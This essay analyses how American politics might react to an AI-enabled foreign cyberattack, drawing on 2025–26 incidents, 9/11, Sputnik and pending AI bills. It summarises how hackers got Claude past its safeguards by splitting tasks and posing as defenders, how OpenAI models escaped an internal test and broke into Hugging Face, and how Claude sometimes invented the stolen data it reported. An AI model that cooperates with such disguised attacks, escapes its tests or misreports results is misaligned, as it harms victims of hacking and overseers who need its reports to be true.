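After an attack, Republicans would probably be the first to shift toward supporting faster AI, and would shift furthest. In the September polls, a narrow majority of them thought AI was developing too fast, and Trump's voters were almost evenly divided between pausing and continuing to build. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 77 percent of Democrats. A modest shift would turn these Republican majorities into minorities.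 Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down. Although 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in September, a rally effect after the attack could make more of them willing to listen to him.

Legislators who wanted a testing law could still point to public support. In another September poll, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. But it is easy to prefer such a candidate in peacetime, and in the weeks after the attack the same voters might care much more about who would protect them from China.

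Policymakers may also be less cautious than the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents. Most senior officials and members of Congress fit that description. They could speed up AI development after an attack without public demand for it, and a public that mainly wanted China punished might not object.

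Cooperation with China itself looks most at risk. When Fox News asked about coordinating with "other countries", which could mean Britain or Japan, only 51 percent were in favor. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, just 5 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for relations with China. Support for a joint agreement with China would surely start well below half if its government had just cut off the heating in five American cities.

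## What followed the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and July 2026, Americans had three real events to react to, rather than the imagined attacks and general questions about AI used in surveys. Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its model to spy on companies and governments. Hackers who were probably Iranian tampered with more than thirty water systems in Minnesota. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an accident that involved no foreign state.

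None of these events is known to have killed anyone, so they are a poor guide to the January attack. But they differ in whom people blamed, what part AI played and how much harm people felt, and comparing them may help explain what people demanded afterwards and why they got little of it.

### A spying campaign that few people noticed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, the hackers got Claude, Anthropic's model, to cooperate by dividing the operation into small tasks and telling Claude that it was helping to fix security flaws. They also built a framework that let it run ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude then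 did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to judging the value of the stolen data, while humans supervised. The hackers tried about thirty targets and broke into a handful.

Anthropic, whose product the hackers had used, attributed the attack to a country and described AI's role in it at the same time. Hardly anyone outside the targeted organisations would have noticed the attack if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

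The disclosure alarmed Senator Murphy about AI and Pavlich about China. In his post calling for AI regulation, Murphy told people to "wake the f up" and warned that "this is going to destroy us". He did not mention China in the words that Axios quoted. A week later, Pavlich described the campaign as part of China's "cold war on the United States" and wanted the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War to draw up her offensive plan.

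Just Security's article called for funding and expertise to protect hospitals, schools and other poorly defended targets, and for stronger safeguards in AI models. Ideally, it argued, the United States would strengthen safeguards while China required more of its own developers, because both countries have an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using their models. So at least some people responded to an attack blamed on China by proposing safety measures in both countries. The article also presented these measures as a way to keep America's technical lead over China, which probably increased their appeal in Washington.

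### What Anthropic asked Congress for

On 17 December the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on the campaign. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, called for companies and government bodies to test models for safety and security faster, and for the United States to stop selling high-performance chips to China. According to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, his reason was that even if American companies put safeguards in their models, the attackers would "find other ways to access this technology".

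Testing American models is a safety response, at least if it is mandatory, and a chip ban is a rivalry response. Graham evidently saw no conflict between them. Chinese hackers who can't use Claude will look for a Chinese model, so anyone who worries about misuse has a reason to care how good Chinese models are. A chip ban would also suit Anthropic's business, since it competes with Chinese developers.

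Royal Hansen, a vice president of security at Google, told the committee that defenders needed to use AI too. Businesses had already begun spending on AI-related threats. In a KPMG survey of security executives, seven in ten said they spent at least a tenth of their cybersecurity budget on these threats, although only 38 percent saw AI-powered attacks as a major challenge over the next two to three years.

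Some committee members were annoyed with Anthropic, even though they had a foreign enemy to blame. They asked why the company had needed two weeks to identify the attackers. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, couldn't understand why a request to find someone's vulnerabilities hadn't set off an instant alert. Graham replied that the hackers had used a great deal of skill and money to get around the safeguards. This exchange fits an experiment by Carro and Lagnado, in which people blamed an AI's developer heavily even though a user had ordered the hacking.

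### Doubts about the AI, and a decision on chips

Several security experts thought people were overstating the AI's role. Claude had sometimes invented the data and passwords it said it had stolen, and researchers outside Anthropic also criticised the quality of AI-written malware. Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that AI was making hacking easier but had not led to new kinds of attack. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a start-up that sells AI for finding software flaws, said a single agent tends to lose track of a long operation, while several agents interfere with each other. He also said a model asked to find a way into a system will report something whether or not a way in exists, and compared it to a dog that brings something back when told to fetch a ball that isn't there.

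Someone who hears such doubts about Claude's reliability as an assistant has less reason to want limits on AI, but can be just as angry with China for the spying. The doubts have also become less convincing. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse of its models, which CyberScoop summarised as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

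Around the time of the hearing, the Trump administration decided to sell China more powerful chips, contrary to what Graham had asked. Just Security's article warned that this would help China produce unsafe models faster. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for defence against hackers, lost more than a third of its workforce during 2025.

The administration loosened the chip rules even though China was the obvious culprit, Anthropic had publicly accused it, and a witness had asked Congress for a chip ban, which was already a familiar proposal. This counts against the view that an attack automatically feeds rivalry. But the accusation came from a company, not the president, and no one died or lost heat or water. An attack that most people don't feel puts very little pressure on a government that has other reasons to trade.

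### An attack on water during a war

The cyberattacks on Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026 had effects that residents could notice. In Braham, a city of about 1,700, hackers shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant, and for a time residents had only the water already in the tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). The city asked people to use less water for a few hours. Workers then took manual control of a pump and restored the flow, and Braham still held its annual Pie Day soon afterwards (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the water running throughout.

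The campaign turned out to be much wider, reaching at least 12 states and 100 municipalities, according to CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. The worst attack was in Georgia, where hackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, and officials briefly told people to boil their water. CSIS rated that attack medium in severity and every other attack medium-low or low, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

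The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iranian hackers had been attacking American targets throughout the war, mostly without making headlines. In theory, these were close to ideal conditions for a rivalry response, because a wartime enemy had apparently attacked the drinking water of small towns in the Midwest.

### A president who did not want to name the enemy

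Intelligence officials soon said Iran was probably responsible. By 10 August they blamed its Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said researchers would be right to treat Iran as the culprit "until proven otherwise". A group calling itself APT Iran claimed responsibility, though Iranian hackers often exaggerate what they have done.

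President Trump blamed Minnesota. "They're grossly incompetent," he told reporters on 31 July, adding that Iran had bigger problems to worry about. Tim Walz, the state's Democratic governor, answered that Trump knew exactly who was responsible and had no plan to win the war (both remarks reported in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, 2026). The FBI would not say whom it suspected. As of 13 August, no American agency had formally accused Iran (GZERO Media, 2026).

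Nikita Shah, who wrote the CSIS analysis, suggested that Trump may have played down Iran's role to protect the negotiations with Tehran. Shah also doubted that Iran's leaders had ordered the attacks. The war had damaged their communications and left power scattered among factions, so middle-ranking officers might have acted alone, or one faction might have wanted to wreck the talks. Jim Geraghty of National Review offered a less flattering explanation, which was that if Trump admitted Iran was attacking Americans' water, the public might be upset about his latest cancellation of a large strike on the country.

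Either way, a president who doesn't want a bigger confrontation can restrain a rivalry response by declining to name an enemy. The argument that the enemy draws the anger depends on the president naming one. After two hundred deaths, blaming a governor would be much harder, but a president engaged in delicate talks might still find reasons to wait for more evidence.

The quarrel between Trump and Walz also casts doubt on the idea that a foreign attack would unite Americans. Wayne's experiment gave some reason to expect unity, since neither party likes Iran. But Democrats blamed the president's cuts to cybersecurity, and the president blamed a Democratic state. The war had already divided the country, and perhaps people unite only over an attack serious enough to frighten them. This one was not that serious, since it meant a few hours of saving water in Braham.

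### Default passwords and new grants

*The cyberattacks on U.S. water systems* (Weitzman, 2026) collects six commentaries on the attacks, three labeled as from the left and three as from the right. In the passages it quotes, nobody called for retaliation against Iran or for limits on AI. Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, wanted at least $3 billion in new grants because small towns were having to defend themselves against foreign governments. David Manney of PJ Media wanted mayors to prove that their utilities had removed default passwords. Only the Washington Post's editorial board mentioned AI, and it did so to urge water operators to be more careful.

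Cybersecurity Dive reported that the National Association of Water Companies was also asking Congress to create a body to help develop security standards, similar to the one that helps regulate electricity companies. An expert quoted in ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* called for more grants and a binding federal directive on basic security. Nate George, the mayor of Braham, complained that states order towns to upgrade their equipment without paying for the upgrades.

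New York's governor announced $9 million in grants for water systems within weeks, even though hackers had apparently not hit the state. That was far less than the $3 billion Easterly wanted. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, was pessimistic about a larger response. He told McLaughlin that it is hard to ask people who are already angry about prices and data centres to pay ten cents more for electricity and 15 cents more for water. Without leadership from senior officials, he said, "I don't think another attack is going to get us there."

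Lee's pessimism is worth taking seriously, because fewer groups have reason to oppose defensive measures than to oppose a race or a slowdown. Defensive measures still cost money, and water companies had fought earlier security rules in court. If towns can't get help with their passwords after hackers have shut down their pumps, an attack by itself seems unlikely to produce a complicated law on AI testing.

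The lack of a visible response to the water attacks is weak evidence that the United States did not retaliate. Shah thought it highly likely that the country would respond with secret cyber operations, which the public might never hear about. The United States was also already at war with Iran, so any extra strike would be hard to tell apart from the rest of the fighting.

### Whether AI helped to attack the water systems

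The hackers used simple methods. They looked for controllers connected to the internet, often with default passwords or none, then changed the passwords to lock out the operators. Logging in with a default password doesn't require AI, but AI could help a hacker find many towns that use one.

On 19 August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned about AI-written attack scripts in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Hackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies thought the hackers were mainly studying their targets and preparing for later attacks.

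This does not show that AI helped to shut down the pumps in Braham. The July hackers had mostly targeted controllers made by a different company, Rockwell Automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* discussed the new warning alongside the suspected Iranian attacks on water systems. The same people may well be behind both sets of attacks, but the agencies did not connect them. The agencies gave only practical advice for plant operators, such as installing patches and taking controllers off the internet. A warning for engineers is unlikely to discuss regulating AI companies, but this one does show how easily officials can treat AI-written attacks as an ordinary security problem.

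No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether the water attacks changed their views on Iran, AI or anything else. Answers to Quinnipiac's general question about harm from AI showed no real change in September. By 24 August, Small Wars Journal's staff described the attacks as disappearing into the media's "rear-view mirror".

### An accident with no foreign enemy

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, five days before the attacks in Minnesota began. People didn't have to argue about what AI had done, because OpenAI had admitted it, and there was no enemy to distract them from the company. The only people who felt much direct harm from the break-in worked at the companies involved or used their services.

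Peter Wallich, a former member of the British government's AI Security Institute, called the accident "a clear warning shot". Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted immediate hearings, safety evaluations before release and a government power to intervene when a system poses a serious public risk. Casar and Branch were both asking for safety measures, which would mainly bind American companies.

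The official response was slower. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complained on 30 July that Congress had done nothing significant. The next day, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, jointly asked OpenAI to brief them on why it had failed to notice and stop its own models. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was polite, and they assured OpenAI that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist". The two agreed across party lines on what had happened and whose models had done it, on the same day that the president was blaming Minnesota for the water attacks.

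Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked several experts whether the accident would lead to regulation. Connor Leahy, whose organisation Control AI campaigns against superintelligence, said that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, thought the accident might not be enough to bring regulation on its own, but that it came soon after Mythos had alarmed American officials. If he is right, the effect of an event depends on what people were already worried about, and officials were more nervous in July 2026 than in November 2025.

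Representative Lieu's call for kill switches and the developers' voluntary commitments in September are consistent with this. It isn't possible to say how much the accident contributed, since the White House had already moved towards testing in the spring because of Mythos.

The accident also exposed a gap in officials' testing arrangements. OpenAI had held back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the government's request, and released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. But the break-in began in a private test inside the company, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary window for government testing did not cover such tests. The accident therefore gave people a clearer reason to extend safety rules to internal use than an attack by foreign users of a released model would have.

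### China came into it anyway

People's attention can turn to rivalry even without a foreign culprit, as it did when an accident at an American company brought China into the discussion. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The company used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that the United States should support open models, which anyone can run on their own computers, so that American companies would not have to depend on Chinese ones in an emergency. After an AI broke into Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, who runs the company, wanted defenders to have models without restrictions. Neither he nor OpenAI called for more regulation.

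Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, used the same facts to argue against treating AI as a contest between two countries, because a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict powerful open models anyway. He thought they would then have to provide defensive AI themselves, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

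Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Chatham House published an article criticising both governments for still arguing about who should have which models and not about what the models could do. Investors were worried about Kimi K3, a powerful new Chinese model, and the American administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. That ban would not have prevented the accident, because OpenAI's models were running on American chips in an American data centre.

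Competition with China already shaped how Washington discussed AI, and it continued to do so after an accident. This weakens the idea that people would worry about AI safety if the culprit were not foreign. It also means that some of the talk of rivalry after the January attack would have happened without the attack.

### Attacks since then in which AI's role is clearer

None of the three events combined a known role for AI, a foreign attacker and harm that the public felt. Some later cases come closer, but they are all espionage.

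In July 2026 hackers spent about four days inside Taiwanese government networks. They mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli security company Dream. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reported that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the use of AI but did not say which country was responsible. Many people suspected China. After the Minnesota attack, by contrast, Americans had a likely culprit but no finding on whether AI was used.

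Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described several more operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups had used Claude. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than twenty organisations. The hackers built a system that detected when security software had flagged their malware, then rewrote the code until it evaded detection. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) connected the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

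The September report also covered ordinary criminals, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools, and people who used Claude to develop software for weapons. Punishing one rival wouldn't stop all of these, so a broad pattern of misuse is a better argument for rules on AI models than a single Russian campaign would be. But a broad pattern, presented as a collection of case studies, gets less attention than the first large attack of its kind, which Anthropic had announced ten months earlier, in November 2025.

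### Comparing the reactions

| | Anthropic's disclosure | Minnesota water attacks | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom people blamed** | China, and to some extent Anthropic | Iran, Minnesota or Trump | OpenAI |
| **What AI did** | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Unconfirmed | Broke in without instructions to do so |
| **Harm the public felt** | Almost none | A few hours' disruption, and a boil-water notice in Georgia | Almost none |
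| **What people demanded** | AI regulation, testing, a chip ban, American dominance, better defences | Money, security standards, better passwords | Compulsory testing, incident reports, hearings, stronger American open models |
| **What happened soon afterwards** | A hearing, while the administration allowed sales of more powerful chips to China | State grants, but no formal accusation by mid-August | A bipartisan request for a briefing |

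The fairest comparison is between the attack Anthropic disclosed and the OpenAI accident. In both cases, people knew that an American model had done the hacking, and few members of the public noticed any harm. The main difference is that the Chinese government was behind the attack Anthropic disclosed. Both events led to demands for AI safety. China's involvement seems to have prompted additional demands for a chip ban and American dominance, while others still called for regulation. This favours the view that an attack by a foreign state would feed both rivalry and concern about AI safety.

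The response to the Minnesota water attacks suggests that calls for AI regulation may depend more on what people learn about AI's role than on whether the attacker is foreign. A foreign state was the chief suspect both in those attacks and in the campaign Anthropic reported. The water attacks disrupted people's lives far more, but people called for AI regulation only after the campaign, in which AI was known to have done most of the work. Hardly anyone is likely to demand limits on AI after an attack that seems to have required only a list of default passwords.

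These are suggestions, and three cases can't establish them. The silence about AI after Minnesota has at least four other possible explanations. The country was at war, so Iran and the conduct of the war were more pressing subjects. The president and the governor were having an argument that reporters wanted to cover. Bad passwords were easy to blame. The harm was so slight that people may not have looked for a deeper cause. The first pair has a problem too, because Mythos alarmed Washington between the two events, so demands for regulation might have grown by July 2026 even if the culprit had been Chinese.

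Journalists' choice of sources may also explain some of the pattern. Those who wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI quoted AI researchers and technology companies, while those who wrote about Braham quoted water engineers and the mayor. People tend to talk about their own field, so the contrast may reflect whom reporters called more than what the public wanted. After the January attack, reporters called people from all of these groups.

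Most of the people who called for action after the attacks were asking for something they already wanted. Casar had been calling for AI regulation before OpenAI's accident. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, was sending volunteers to protect rural water plants before the attack in Minnesota, and by August he was asking the federal government to pay for the work. More people listened to them after the attacks, but there is little sign in any of the three cases that an attack changed what they were asking for.

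## How 9/11 and Sputnik became policy, and which plans are ready now

People responded to the attacks of 2025 and 2026 by asking for what they already wanted, which would not surprise political scientists. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments seldom invent a policy during a crisis. Officials, academics and lobbyists work on proposals for years, often with little hope of success, and look for a problem that might interest others in them. A crisis or an election then opens what Kingdon called a *policy window*, a short period in which someone can attach a ready proposal to the problem everyone is talking about, even if they wrote it for a different one. The window closes once people lose interest or decide the government has done enough.

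Thomas Birkland tested part of this idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes did far more damage but had less effect on policy, partly because few organised experts lobbied for better preparation. Seismologists and engineers did lobby after earthquakes. Campaigners for and against nuclear power drew opposite lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. AI looks most like nuclear power, since people on every side are already organised.

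The theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Somebody has usually already proposed whatever a government ends up doing, so a test of the theory should also include ready proposals that governments passed over or delayed.

### From 9/11 to Iraq

In a Gallup poll that ended the day before the 9/11 attacks, 51 percent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush's performance. Less than two weeks later 90 percent did, the largest rally effect Gallup had ever recorded. Within three days of the attacks, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one dissenting vote. Six weeks after the attacks, Bush signed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought unsuccessfully in the 1990s.

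The proposal to overthrow Saddam Hussein was also several years old. In January 1998 a group that included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz wrote to President Clinton urging him to remove Saddam from power. That October Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official American policy but did not authorise an invasion. By September 2001 Rumsfeld was secretary of defence and Wolfowitz was his deputy. On the afternoon of the attacks Rumsfeld told the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that his instinct was to hit Saddam at the same time as Osama bin Laden, according to an aide's notes cited in the 9/11 Commission's report. Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq at Camp David that weekend. Bush chose Afghanistan first, but in November he asked Rumsfeld about plans for war in Iraq.

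Officials linked Iraq to the attacks in two ways. They described contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, some of which turned out to be doubtful or imaginary. They also asked Americans to imagine a future attack by hijackers whom Saddam had armed with chemical or biological weapons. The second argument didn't require Iraq to have been involved in 9/11.

Much of the public already suspected Saddam. In a Time/CNN poll two days after the attacks, 78 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that he was personally involved, and in August 2003 a Washington Post poll still found 69 percent. This mistaken belief was convenient for the Bush administration, but the political scientists Scott Althaus and Devon Largio concluded that the administration had inherited it more than created it.

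Gallup found that 52 percent of Americans favoured invading Iraq in February 2001, 74 percent that November, and 53 percent in August 2002. The effect of 9/11 on opinion had almost disappeared within a year, but by then the war had powerful supporters and a military plan. The United States invaded in March 2003. AI safety advocates who hope to use a disaster as the war's supporters used 9/11 would need allies in similarly senior jobs.

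### The inquiry came after the invasion

The 9/11 attacks led to reflection as well as war. The victims' families demanded an independent inquiry and eventually got one.

President Bush opposed an independent commission in May 2002, arguing that Congress's intelligence committees should investigate. He changed his position that September under pressure from victims' families and Congress, and signed the law creating the 9/11 Commission in November, 14 months after the attacks. The commission then struggled to get money, documents and time. At first the White House also refused to let Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testify in public.

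The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, 16 months after the invasion of Iraq, that it had found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in attacking the United States. It also made 41 recommendations. Congress passed the main ones that December, creating a director of national intelligence and writing the National Counterterrorism Center into law. Progress on other recommendations was poor. When the commission's former members graded the government's progress in 2005, they gave five Fs, twelve Ds and one A minus.

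Reflection therefore did happen, but more slowly than retaliation, and it was mostly about how intelligence agencies worked. Opponents with something to lose caused some of the delay, and would probably cause delay after an AI-enabled attack too. If the imagined attack took place in January 2027 and a commission followed the 9/11 commission's timetable, it would report in about November 2029. By then, AI companies would have replaced the models it was investigating many times over.

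Defensive proposals also had mixed success, even when they were ready and had respectable backers. Seven months before 9/11, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a new homeland security agency. The government didn't act on the idea until after the attacks had killed about three thousand people, and even then Bush resisted creating a department until June 2002. Congress created one that November.

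### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Most Americans had paid little attention to earlier signs of Soviet progress, including a long-range missile test that August.

President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the public. Five days after the launch he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions about national security "one iota", and one admiral dismissed it as a "hunk of iron". Secret U-2 spy flights had given Eisenhower some reason for confidence, but he could not say so in public. Then in November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite with a dog inside, and in December an American rocket exploded on the launch pad on live television.

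Within a year of Sputnik the government had created ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act. The act provided student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. It is a good example of Kingdon's theory, because supporters of federal aid for education had been failing for years when Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, suggested calling their bill a defence measure.

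Eisenhower's caution still made a difference. He insisted on a civilian space agency, although many people wanted the military to run the programme. He also rejected much of the Gaither report, a secret study that called for many more missiles and a huge network of fallout shelters.

The leaked Gaither report encouraged talk of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Some forecasts had been for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by the early 1960s, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. The Kennedy administration still carried on with a large missile build-up. A rival's achievement, secrecy and an election had together led to a race against an opponent who was mostly behind.

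American politicians and investors still use the Sputnik comparison. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and impressive AI model, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even without an attack, people who wanted fewer rules used a rival's success to argue their case.

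### Where the comparisons fail

| | 9/11 | Sputnik | The January attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was responsible** | A terrorist group | A superpower, which attacked nobody | A state that may also develop powerful AI |
| **Deaths** | Nearly 3,000 | None | About 200 |
| **The technology** | Airliners, which people knew and mostly trusted | A satellite, which was new and widely admired | AI agents, which are new and widely feared |
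| **Objections to the technology beforehand** | Mostly noise and pollution | Almost none | Lost jobs, misuse, loss of human control |
| **What building more of it would achieve** | Nothing | It would match the rival's feat | It would match the weapon, but might not protect water plants |

These differences help the case for limits on AI in one way and hurt it in another. Such limits already have supporters and drafts, so they have a much better chance than the precedents suggest. In 1957 nobody had drafted a bill to slow down satellites, and in 2001 nobody was campaigning for airlines to prove that their aircraft were under control. But a state with its own AI industry could gain if the United States decided to build less AI, whereas al-Qaeda had no airliner industry to benefit from American limits. That makes the Sputnik response more tempting than it was after 9/11.

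The Iraq war also suggests that a country might not direct its response at its attacker. Suppose Iran used agents running on a Chinese model to shut off the water in the five cities. Washington has far more proposals for dealing with Chinese AI than with Iranian AI. An official could justify all the proposals on Chinese AI by calling China the supplier, whether or not China's government had known about the attack.

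### Measures against Chinese AI are furthest along

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to put three China-focused export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The measures would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced them as a threat to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In August two senators added a bipartisan package of four more bills that would, among other things, tighten export controls and track China's AI capabilities (IANS 2026, *US senators target China tech loopholes*).

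In November a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia gave the stalled proposals "new life", according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

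This is almost exactly what Kingdon would have predicted. The proposals were months old, a shock gave people a reason to look at them again, and a bill that the president would find hard to veto was about to leave Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Opponents included Tiahrt (2026), who argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without the measures, to avoid harming the American chip industry.

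House Republicans have also prepared a plan for Chinese AI models, especially *open-weight* ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of an investigation the committee began in April with the House Homeland Security Committee. The two chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

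The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, making companies list the AI components in their products, and setting up an American programme to build open-weight models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The administration had already banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

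The chairmen used a real attack to support their plan. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen called the breaches "an early warning", although they had started their investigation five months before the breaches began.

The House Homeland Security Committee warned that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An attacker could also remove the safeguards from an equally capable American open-weight model. This evidence therefore supports limits on all open-weight models at least as well as it supports the first group of recommendations, which is headed "Build the American Alternative".

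If the chip measures become law in December, Congress couldn't pass them in response to an attack in January. It would want to do something new, and the House report would be an obvious source of proposals.

### Building faster mostly needs no new law

The 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI strategy, calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the Pentagon. A president can do much of this through orders and contracts, which would give the plan a big advantage in the weeks after an attack. The officials in charge already believe in it.

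However, the government might not be able to speed up AI development much. American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without an emergency. Congress could easily increase science spending after Sputnik because it had been so low, and the National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled within two years. If a president wanted to make a dramatic gesture on AI in 2027, companies might already have bought most of the available chips.

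### Compulsory testing has several drafts

Support for compulsory safety rules grew during 2026 without a deadly foreign attack, mainly because of AI accidents and expert warnings. In June Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not signed on to. None of the three main AI bills, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws.

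The bills differ in who would check the models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would use independent organisations to evaluate it. FRONTIER would also use independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would use its government evaluators, and would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

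The SAFE AI Act's sponsors support it for somewhat different reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed clear rules and letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Neither argument depends on a foreign enemy. But Jacobs also mentioned critical infrastructure and national security, and after the January attack she could put those first.

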